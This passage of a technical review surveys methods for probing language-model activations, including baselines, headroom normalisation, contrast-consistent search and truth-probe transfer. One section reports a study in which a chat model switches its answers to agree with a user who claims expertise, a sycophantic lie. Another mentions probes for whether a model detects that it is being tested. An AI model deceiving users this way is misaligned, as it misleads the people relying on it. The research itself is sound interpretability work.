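Restricting the probe did not settle the matter either. With 1,024 training examples or fewer, probes for the type of grammatical relation scored higher on BERT's fixed word vectors than on its sixth layer. They scored higher on the sixth layer only with more examples.

The hypothesis also offers another explanation for the well-known finding that parts of speech can be read best from BERT's lower layers and relations across the sentence best from its middle layers. Earlier studies reported this pattern, which suggested that BERT processes language in the same order as traditional software. Kunz and Kuhlmann could read a word's immediate neighbours best from layers 2 and 3, and words two or three positions away best from layers 5 and 6. If parts of speech depend mostly on close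 neighbours and sentence relations on more distant words, the same order would appear even if the layers encoded no grammar.

Kunz and Kuhlmann showed that a syntax probe could use this shortcut, but not that any particular probe does. The shortcut is less plausible for relations between distant words, because accuracy was already below 15% for words three positions away. However, they note that a probe might work with only approximate information about the neighbour, such as a different form of the same word.

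### What activations add to a baseline

Researchers can correct for what the input gives away by subtracting the score of a probe on a simple baseline, such as fixed word vectors, much as Pimentel and colleagues did for BERT. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that this subtraction can hide what the researchers are looking for.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 words have only one possible tag, and the other 100 have two equally likely ones. A probe on the word vectors gets the 900 right and guesses half of the rest correctly, for an accuracy of 95%. Suppose also that a layer stores only the correct tags of the 100 ambiguous words. A probe on this layer gets those 100 right and guesses the other 900. If the most common tag covers 20% of them, its accuracy is 28%. Subtracting the word-vector accuracy from the layer's gives −67 points, even though the layer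 contains the tags that the word vectors leave ambiguous.

Conditional probing gives the probe the baseline B and the activation h together:

gain = score on [B; h] − score on [B; 0]

The square brackets mean that the two lists of numbers are joined into one, and the zeros fill the space of the missing activation. In the example, the joint probe scores 100%, so the gain is 5 points. The gain is not reduced when the layer omits information that the word vectors already provide.

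Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to ELMo with linear probes, using the fixed word vectors as the baseline. They measured the scores in bits, as the reduction in uncertainty that the best linear probe achieves:

| Property | Difference: layer 1 | Difference: layer 2 | Conditional gain: layer 1 | Conditional gain: layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
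| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

For parts of speech, the first layer's lead over the second shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so about half of it came from information that the word vectors already held. The first layer still leads, whereas probe selectivity had ranked the second layer higher. In RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, the simple difference suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the upper layers, but the conditional gain showed that the part missing from the word vectors persists much deeper.

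This does not rule out the context-only hypothesis. The baseline contained only the word's own vector, so anything the activation reveals about neighbouring words counts as a gain. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to add the neighbouring words' vectors to the baseline.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A gain of 0.2 could be nearly everything there was to find or only a small part of it. Garg therefore adds an upper reference point. Let T be the property, S a declared set of simple inputs, and F the full input to the network:

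floor = 1 − E[Var(T | S)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | F)] / Var(T)

Var(T | S) is the variance that remains in T once S is known, and E averages it over all inputs. The floor is therefore the highest R² that anyone could reach from the simple inputs, and the ceiling is the highest R² from the full input. The distance between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

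normalised score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A score of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple inputs, and 1 means it recovers everything the full input reveals. No probe can exceed the true ceiling, because the network computes its activations from the full input. A probe can fall below the floor, because the network may have discarded some of the simple inputs. If the floor and ceiling are exact, the normalised score can therefore understate what the activations add, but not overstate it.

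### The meta-analysis transformer

Garg tested the idea on a task where both reference points can be calculated. A meta-analysis combines several studies of the same effect. In Garg's simulations, each of 32 studies reports an estimated effect and its sampling variance σ², which measures the error due to chance. The true effect also varies from study to study, with a variance τ² that the transformer is never given. The transformer has to predict the overall effect, so it should weight each study by 1/(σ² + τ²).

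Suppose two studies have sampling variances of 0.1 and 0.4. If τ² is 0, their weights are 10 and 2.5, totaling 12.5. If τ² is 0.4, the weights are 2 and 1.25, totaling 3.25. The sampling variances are the same in both cases, so we can only tell the cases apart by inferring τ² from how widely the reported effects scatter.

The probe's target was the logarithm of the total weight. The simple inputs were the sampling variances, and the full input added the reported effects. Garg then tested the largest transformer on data in which sampling variance typically made up 71% of a study's total variance, compared with 31% in training:

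| Test data | Probe R² | Floor | Ceiling | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.63 / 0.81 = 0.78 |
| Shifted | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.31 / 0.38 = 0.82 |

From the raw scores, one might conclude that the transformer's representation broke down on unfamiliar data. But the ceiling fell even more than the probe's score did, and the transformer recovered about the same share of a smaller headroom. (The normalised scores varied by 0.06 to 0.08 between training runs, so the small rise means nothing.)

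Conditional probing alone would have been misleading here. Using linear probes throughout, Garg found that the gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31. But the headroom estimated with linear predictors also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the share recovered stayed at 0.95. That share is higher than 0.78 because a linear predictor cannot reach the true ceiling. The normalised score therefore depends on how well researchers estimate the ceiling, but it did not fall in either calculation.

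Meanwhile, the transformer's prediction error rose twelvefold. Relative to the error of an ideal estimator that knows τ², it went from 3% higher to about twice as large. The shifted data contain less information about τ², so no model could have matched the ideal estimator, and Garg did not calculate the lowest achievable error. The stable normalised score shows that the activations still held most of the available information about the weights, but the transformer may have used it less well.

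### Two ways for headroom to vanish

If the headroom is close to zero, even a perfect representation can't raise the probe's score above the floor. Garg proves this can happen for two reasons. Let Z be the hidden quantity the network has to infer (here τ²) and X the additional evidence (here the reported effects).

The first is weak target sensitivity, where the property hardly depends on Z:

headroom ≤ E[L² × Var(Z | S)] / Var(T)

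L is the most that T can change per unit change in Z. If a study has a sampling variance of 10, raising τ² from 0 to 0.4 lowers its weight only from 0.100 to 0.096. When the sampling variances are this large, they predict the total weight almost perfectly, so the floor is close to the ceiling.

The second is weak identification, where the evidence reveals little about Z:

headroom ≤ M² × I(X; Z | S) / (2 × Var(T))

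M is the widest range T can cover as Z varies, and I(X; Z | S) is the information X provides about Z beyond what the simple inputs S provide. If most of the scatter in the reported effects comes from chance errors, nobody can work out τ² from them, and the ceiling drops towards the floor.

In the shifted data, the headroom shrank by about 0.44. The rising floor accounted for 0.08 of this and the falling ceiling for 0.36, so the main problem was that the data contained less information about τ².

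The reference points can also differ between real datasets. Garg probed scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, for a similar measure of precision. The raw score was 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. Knowing only how thoroughly each cell had been measured was enough to score 0.60 on the first dataset but only 0.13 on the second, so the model recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%.

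### Place names and coordinates

Garg also calculated floors for published probes of language models, including a widely cited study of geography. For *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) compiled separate lists of 39,585 places around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. They also collected historical figures, works of entertainment and news headlines, each with a date. They ran each name or headline through open Llama-2 language models, saved the activation at its last token, and trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of the places and the dates of the other items. Nonlinear probes performed barely any better. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

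Gurnee and Tegmark also identified a weakness in their evidence. A probe could draw a good map from activations that only record which country each place is in, by assigning each country its average coordinates. The countries' locations would then come from the probe's training, not from the model. To test this, they left out one country at a time when training the probe. They measured the error for each target place as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to the target's true location than the target's own prediction was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. When they left out boroughs of New York instead, it rose from 0.262 to 0.433, not much better than chance. They consider the test weak evidence that the model itself represents space, because the activations might also record larger regions that span several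 countries.

Garg's floor measures a different shortcut, the spelling of the name. It comes from predictors that see only how often each sequence of two to four characters occurs in the name, trained on the same examples as the probes:

| Dataset | Floor from spelling | Probe, Llama-2-7B | Probe, Llama-2-70B | Normalised scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 and 0.77 |
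| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 and 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 and 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 and 0.58 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 and 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 and 0.54 |

Spelling predicts so much partly because many names include the location. About a quarter of the world place names include a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", and many names in New York contain a borough or a number. For the world and the United States, the probes still do much better than spelling. For New York, the smaller model's probe scores below the floor, and the larger model's probe scores within the floor's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37). Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that sufficiently large models might form detailed maps of individual cities, but the larger model may just make better use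 of clues in the names.

The normalised scores in this table are less reliable than those for the meta-analysis transformer. Nobody can estimate the ceiling, because predicting a city's location from its name requires knowledge that the probe's training examples do not contain. Garg sets the ceiling to 1, the highest possible value, which can only lower a positive score. If the true ceiling for world places were 0.95, the smaller model's score would be about 0.80 instead of 0.70. The floor could make the scores too high, since a better predictor might extract more from the spelling.

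The floor also has a slightly different meaning here. In practice, Garg measures how much a predictor can learn about location from spelling and a limited number of examples. The formal definition would leave no headroom, because character counts almost always identify the name and so in theory contain as much information as the full input. A score above Garg's floor shows that the language model contributed something, which could be a fact memorised in training or something computed from the name.

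### When the baseline knows some geography

Spelling is only one possible choice of simple input. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used static word vectors, which summarise the words that tend to occur near a given word in a large collection of text. Places in the same country share a language, a currency and institutions, so their names tend to appear among similar words. One baseline averages the vectors of the words in a name. A stronger one has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, so that two places with the same name have different vectors. Barenholtz trained linear probes on each and tested them on the same 5,984 places:

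| Input to the probe | R², latitude and longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Averaged word vectors (Wikipedia) | 0.61 and 0.66 | 2,879 km |
| One vector per Wikipedia article | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km |

With the article vectors as the floor and a ceiling of 1, Llama-2-7B recovers about half of the headroom, compared with 70% above spelling. (Only places with an article vector are included, so the two figures are not exactly comparable.)

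The article vectors are a demanding baseline because they already specify which place is meant, while Llama-2 has to infer this from the name. They also come from Wikipedia, the source of the place names. More importantly, they contain knowledge of the world extracted from text. If Llama-2 learned from the same word associations, it would still have learned geography. A spelling baseline tests whether the name reveals the location, while an article-vector baseline tests whether the model goes beyond fixed associations between words. A result can pass one test and fail the other, so researchers need to declare the baseline before they see the probe's score, as Garg recommends, or report several baselines of increasing strength.

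To examine Llama-2's advantage, Barenholtz also scored a predictor that is given only a place's country and always predicts that country's average coordinates. Its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than Llama-2's. A high R² on world places therefore cannot distinguish a map from a list of countries, as Gurnee and Tegmark feared. Within countries, the probe's predictions correlated only weakly with the true positions, at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude.

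Another experiment by Barenholtz suggests that the activations contain more information about a place than its country. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a place's country could linearly predict, then trained a new probe on the remainder. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The original probe had probably fit the large differences between countries at the expense of the smaller ones within them. But when Barenholtz held out whole continents, the R² was negative for every kind of input, so none of the probes had found coordinates that extend to a continent left out of training.

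### User attributes in role-played conversations

A high floor is a particular problem when researchers generate data to display the property they are probing for. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wanted to show users what a chatbot assumes about them. They needed conversations labelled with the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write them. One prompt asked for a conversation with a male user that would reflect his gender.

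Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of linear probes on the activations of the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat. For the reading probes, they appended "I think the age of this user is", or the same phrase with another attribute in place of "age", and used the activation at the last token. For the control probes, they appended nothing and used the activation at the last token of the user's message.

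They then steered the model by adding a probe's direction to its activations while it answered 30 questions per attribute. GPT-4 compared two answers steered in opposite directions and had to match each one to the right kind of user, which guessing would achieve about half the time. The table combines their results with Garg's floors, which come from a classifier that sees only the words and character sequences of the conversation:

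| Attribute | Floor from text | Reading probe | Control probe | Steering success, reading | Steering success, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The reading probes do about as well as the text classifier, and the control probes do slightly worse. Normalised scores are of little use here because the text classifier leaves so little room for improvement. They turn the gender probe's two-point advantage into 0.27 and the education control probe's four-point deficit into −1.17.

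Chen and colleagues argued that their probes were not simply reading the text, because accuracy generally rose in deeper layers. But the probes read only one token position, and each further layer can bring in more information about the words in the rest of the conversation. Accuracy could therefore rise with depth even if the model forms no representation of the user.

The text classifier was almost as accurate when it saw only the user's messages, so the clues are in what the imaginary user writes. It was less accurate when Garg trained it on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama-2-Chat, scoring 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. Garg concludes that the classifier had partly learned the style of the model that wrote the conversations. This is plausible for age and status, because training on Llama-2-Chat's conversations instead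 raised the scores to 0.93 and 0.97. The gender score rose only to 0.77, so Llama-2-Chat's conversations seem to contain weaker clues about gender.

Llama-2-Chat may still represent its users. A model can represent a property that is also obvious from the text, and the steering results suggest that the probes found directions that affect the model's answers. When Chen and colleagues steered it towards low socioeconomic status, for instance, it said there were no direct flights to Hawaii. The control probes, which all scored below the floor, also steered the model better than the reading probes did. Comparing a probe with the floor tests how much we can conclude from its accuracy, but a direction with an unimpressive accuracy may still affect what the model does.

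Chen and colleagues also tried their dashboard with 19 real people, who had not been told to display their attributes. After six turns, its guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. But all the participants had at least a college degree, at least 17 were in the "adult" category, and 11 were women. Guessing that every participant was a college-educated adult woman would have been right at least 82% of the time, averaged across the three attributes. To find out whether the model infers more about users than their wording gives away, researchers would need a more varied group and conversations in which simple text features do not predict the users' attributes.

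## Checking which feature a truth probe reads

A text-only baseline accounts for shortcuts in the wording, but a probe can also pick up the wrong feature from what the network computes. A truth probe, for example, may detect that a statement sounds plausible, that most people believe it, or that it matches an opinion mentioned earlier in the text. To rule out each alternative, researchers need statements for which truth and that alternative give different labels.

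### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers usually train truth probes on labels from people. Such a probe may learn what people consider true rather than what is true, and there are no labels for questions that nobody can answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels.

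The method turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer. For "Are cats mammals?", x⁺ is the question followed by "Yes" and x⁻ is the question followed by "No". The researchers run the language model on both texts and save the activation at the last token of each.

The two activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because only one of the texts is correct. Normalisation is meant to remove the first difference. The researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for the "No" texts. They also rescale the activations, which is less important.

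A linear probe then assigns each text a probability p of being correct. Training minimises this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term measures consistency. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.9 of being correct, "No" should have a probability of 0.1. The second term measures confidence and is small only if the probe considers at least one of the two answers very unlikely. Some examples show why the method needs both terms:

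| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

A probe could reach zero loss by always outputting 0.5 if the loss had only the consistency term, or by rejecting every answer if it had only the confidence term.

To answer a question, the researchers average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and choose "Yes" if the result is above 0.5. The loss does not determine which side of the probe means "correct", so they use the test labels to pick the orientation with the higher accuracy.

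Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets. Averaged over five models, its accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy did not fall (82.1% before and 83.8% after). They argued that CCS finds knowledge stored in a model because few other features would satisfy the same consistency conditions.

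### Why the loss fits any yes/no feature

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes/no feature of the questions satisfies these conditions. Let h be such a feature, for example whether the question contains the letter z, with h = 1 for yes and h = 0 for no. (In this section, h is a feature and not an activation.) Now take a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, and substitute these values into the loss:

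consistency term = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence term = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

The second line holds because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, but its answer to the question is [h + (1 − (1 − h))] / 2 = h, which only indicates whether the question contains a z.

A second theorem extends this to probes that are less than certain. For any probe and any question, replacing both probabilities with one minus their value flips the answer but leaves the consistency term unchanged. The confidence term is also unchanged if it is corrected to treat probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. One can therefore turn any probe into one that gives any chosen list of answers at the same loss.

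The theorems do not prove that CCS will find the wrong feature in practice. A linear probe can only use what it can read from the activations, and training may favour some features over others. Experiments are needed to determine whether training favours truth.

### Planting a random word

Farquhar and colleagues planted a distracting feature and checked whether the probes picked it up. In the main experiment, the 70-billion-weight language model Chinchilla processed film reviews, each followed by a statement that the review was positive or negative. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. They ran CCS 50 times, changing only the probe's random starting weights. They also tried two simpler methods that use no labels. PCA splits the pairs along the direction in which the differences between their activations vary most, and k-means sorts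 these differences into two clusters.

All three methods classified the reviews well without the extra words, but adding the words reduced their accuracy to about 50%. PCA, k-means and many of the 50 CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

The effect varied between models and datasets. On a topic-classification task, PCA and k-means still found the right topic in Chinchilla's activations, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the planted word. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, was less affected, though some CCS probes trained on it also learned the planted word.

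The planted word is the same in both texts of a pair, so it may seem strange that a method based on their differences can find it. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain that the word can change how the model represents the answer that comes before it. Suppose that activations have these values along some direction:

| | "Positive" text | "Negative" text |
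|---|---|---|
| Prompts with "Banana" | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Prompts with "Shed" | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average | 1 | −1 |
| "Banana" after normalisation | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| "Shed" after normalisation | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Normalisation removes the average difference between "positive" and "negative" but leaves the part that depends on the planted word. The remaining values have opposite signs within each pair, as the CCS loss requires, and which one is positive depends on the word.

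### Planting an opinion

A real dataset is unlikely to contain anything like "Banana" and "Shed", so Farquhar and colleagues also tested a prompt that included someone's opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, then stated that she thought the review was either positive or negative, chosen at random. On Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but predicted the review's actual sentiment poorly. T5-FLAN-XXL showed a similar pattern only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

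The researchers point out that the probes may simply have detected whether the answer at the end of the text repeats the word Alice used, rather than the model's representation of her beliefs.

In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies, but it did not include her view of the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave the wrong topic for such texts, as Alice would, while PCA and k-means mostly gave the right one. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this result on three other models, so it is weaker evidence than the first two experiments.

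### A repair that removes planted words

Laurito and colleagues try to remove distracting features before training the probe. They average the two activations in each pair, which largely cancels whatever differs between the two texts, including which one is correct. The planted word is in both texts, so it remains in the average. A clustering algorithm then groups pairs with similar averages, and the researchers normalise each group separately. In the example above, this would turn all the values into zeros and leave the probe nothing to learn from the planted word.

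They repeated the random-word experiment on the model Mistral-7B with 50 probes per method and obtained these average accuracies on the reviews:

| Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 |

A probe trained with labels reached 0.94, so the activations still contained the sentiment of the reviews even when the other methods missed it.

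The repair works only if the distractor is the same in both texts of a pair. "Most people would agree with this answer" is true of one text and false of the other, just like "this answer is correct". Averaging the pair cancels both features, so clustering cannot remove one and keep the other. Laurito and colleagues therefore say that their method does not separate a model's knowledge from knowledge it simulates.

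### Statements and their opposites

Labels prevent a probe from settling on a random word, but not on a feature that correlates with truth. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, were mainly concerned that a probe might detect how probable a text is. They built sets of simple statements and measured the correlation between the truth of a statement and the log probability that Llama-2-70B assigned to it:

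| Dataset | Example | Correlation of truth with probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Baghdad is in China. | 0.85 |
| Negated cities | The city of Paris is not in Japan. | −0.63 |
| Translations | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". | 0.95 |
| Negated translations | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". | −0.89 |
| Larger than | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | not given |
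| Smaller than | Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four. | not given |

The correlation is negative for negated statements because "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false. A probe that detects probable text should therefore do well on the city statements and badly on their negations.

The same transfer test can separate truth from "closely associated", a feature that applies to Paris and France whether or not the sentence contains "not":

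| Statement | True? | Closely associated? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan. | no | no |
| Paris is not in Japan. | yes | no |
| Paris is not in France. | no | yes |

Truth and association always agree in the first two rows and always disagree in the last two, so a probe's score on the first two can't show which one it detects. A probe trained on the first two rows will score 100% on the last two if it detects truth and 0% if it detects association. If it is trained on all four rows, association no longer predicts the label.

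The researchers trained linear probes on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, using the activation at the end of each sentence. The direction of their preferred probe, the mass-mean probe, is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. Unlike this method, logistic regression may tilt its direction away from truth to avoid interference from another feature. The two methods transferred about equally well on the larger models, but shifting activations along the mass-mean direction usually changed the models' true-or-false answers more.

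As another check, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that was neither true nor false and ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes did well on the translations, where probability and truth nearly coincide, but worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones. The models therefore represent something related to truth but distinct from probability.

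### Transfer compared with the wording

Some of these datasets are easy to solve without a language model. Garg trained classifiers on short sequences of words and characters from the statements. Their accuracy was near 50% on most datasets but 99% on "larger than" and 97% on "smaller than". The numbers run from fifty-one to ninety-nine, so a statement that ends in "larger than ninety-eight" can be true only if it begins with ninety-nine. We therefore learn little about the model from a high probe score within either dataset.

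Transfer gives a more useful comparison, because number words do not help with Spanish vocabulary. Garg compared the published mass-mean probes with text classifiers trained and tested on the same datasets:

| Trained on | Tested on | Text only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger and smaller than | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
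| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |

In the first row, probes trained to classify number comparisons as correct or incorrect also worked on translations, where the text classifier was at chance. This is hard to explain unless the model represents correct comparisons and correct translations in a similar way. The second row is also evidence against the probes reading text probability, which would give the wrong answer for most negated translations.

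The probes in the last two rows were trained without the opposite statements. The "larger than" probe on the 13B model scored 0.07 on "smaller than". Guessing at random would have scored about 0.50, so the probe probably detected something like "the first number is larger", which gives the wrong answer when the wording is reversed. The larger model was not always better, since its cities probe scored only 0.37 on the negated cities.

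### How far truth probes transfer

These tests used a few simple kinds of statement. A forum post, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, covered a wider range by training about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, using eight methods, ten layers and 18 datasets, including film reviews, news topics and exam questions. The post divides a probe's accuracy on a new dataset by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. Among probes on middle and late layers, 36% scored above 80% on this measure, and the best probe averaged 92.8%.

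These percentages make the results look better than they are. If the best probe on a dataset scores 99%, recovering 80% of that means an accuracy of 79%. If the best probe scores only 60%, random guessing recovers 83%. In reply to a similar objection, the author said the reference accuracies had seemed sensible, but did not include them in the post.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on simple statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Only probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds. A researcher who tested a single early layer on ordinary statements alone would have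 mistaken its probe for a nearly perfect truth probe.

The probes also failed when a statement required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on a similar task with two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. Probes trained on one-step arithmetic also did poorly on multi-step arithmetic. But Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could judge these statements correctly when asked. If it could not, there may have been little for a truth probe to find. The harder statements were also longer, which could have affected the probes.

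*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others, but did little better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies. To collect these lies, the researchers asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a certain answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie, and used cases where the model kept its own answer as controls.

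The fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot seems to contribute to this failure. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70B model, but 0.62 in the chat version.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has a general truth direction and that training on a single dataset fails to find it. But a linear probe could also do well on every kind of data it was trained on by adding up several specialised features, each of which matters for only one kind. Ruling this out would require the joint probe to succeed on a kind of lie missing from its training data.

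Joint training is still useful. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that training on diverse datasets improves transfer to new ones. It also cites studies in which truth probes were sensitive to paraphrases and typing errors.

### How much the prompt determines the direction

A probe's direction can also depend on the text around the statements. Poulis and colleagues trained one set of probes on plain statements and another on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts about cities, the two directions were almost orthogonal. Different wordings of the question gave very similar directions, so the difference came mainly from whether the prompt included a request for a judgement. Including the question also helped some probes transfer to other topics. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred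 weakly to facts about cities when the question was absent, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when it was included.

Nearly orthogonal directions do not necessarily mean that two probes give different answers. Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and a probe's weights on the latter barely affect its output. Ying and colleagues therefore compare two probes with weights w₁ and w₂ by

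similarity = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated entries with variances of 100 and 0.01, and the probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). The ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which suggests that the probes are nearly opposite. The weighted similarity is 99.91/100.09 = 0.998, and the probes will in fact agree on almost every input.

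The weighted similarity predicted how well probes transferred between datasets almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), compared with 0.56 for the ordinary one. This is not very surprising, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and if one probe works there, another that gives similar scores must work too. Still, the result means that angles between directions are poor evidence about what probes detect, and that researchers should test the probes on each other's data. Poulis and colleagues also did this, and found that probes trained on plain statements lost accuracy on the prompts with the question, with sharp drops at some layers.

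*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measured the effect of wording more systematically, though for a different property. Some researchers probe whether a model can tell that it is being tested. Their probe direction is the average activation on prompts that announce an evaluation minus the average on prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, combined them into 36 pairs and kept the task itself identical. Directions from the same pair of wordings, calculated on different tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but the similarity between directions from different pairs averaged only 0.37.

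The probes' scores changed too. Across four models of different sizes, larger models appeared to detect tests better in 21 of the 36 pairs and worse in the other 15. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Averaging over many wordings would make the ranking of the models more reliable, but adding more test items would hardly help.

Noël points out that researchers calculate truth directions the same way, as Marks and Tegmark did with their mass-mean probes, but did not test truth probes. Truth may be less sensitive to wording, since a statement about Paris is true or false whatever text surrounds it. Until someone repeats the experiment with truth probes, a result from a single prompt format should be taken to apply only to that format.

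### Truth, common belief and what a character believes

A probe could pass every transfer test between cities, translations and numbers without detecting truth. Marks and Tegmark note that because their statements are simple and uncontroversial, they cannot distinguish "true" from "widely believed" or "believed by educated people". More datasets of the same kind would not help, because these properties would coincide in them too.

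Researchers can use popular misconceptions to try to separate truth from related features, such as how likely a text is or what people think. The forum post *How well do truth probes generalise?* used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people and models into plausible but false answers. It reports that 94.6% of the probes that transferred well detected something beyond how likely a text is. In the comments, however, the author doubted that TruthfulQA can separate truth from what people think.

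The results of such tests are also hard to interpret. If a probe classifies "People use only ten percent of their brains" as true, it may be detecting popular belief, or it may be correctly reading a model that has learned the misconception. If it classifies the statement as false, it may be detecting expert belief rather than truth. To separate the two, researchers would need statements on which experts are wrong, and they have no reliable labels for those.

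A theory of how truth directions arise gives some reason to expect this problem. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tended to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. The network first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false statements linearly, because this helped it predict what came next. If language models learn truth directions for the same reason, where a statement falls would depend on which statements it usually appears with, so a misconception that often appears in otherwise accurate texts could end up on the "true" side.

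Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and individuals, because this helps predict internet text. Each set of beliefs would be about as consistent as the truth, so adding consistency conditions to CCS may not single out the model's own knowledge.

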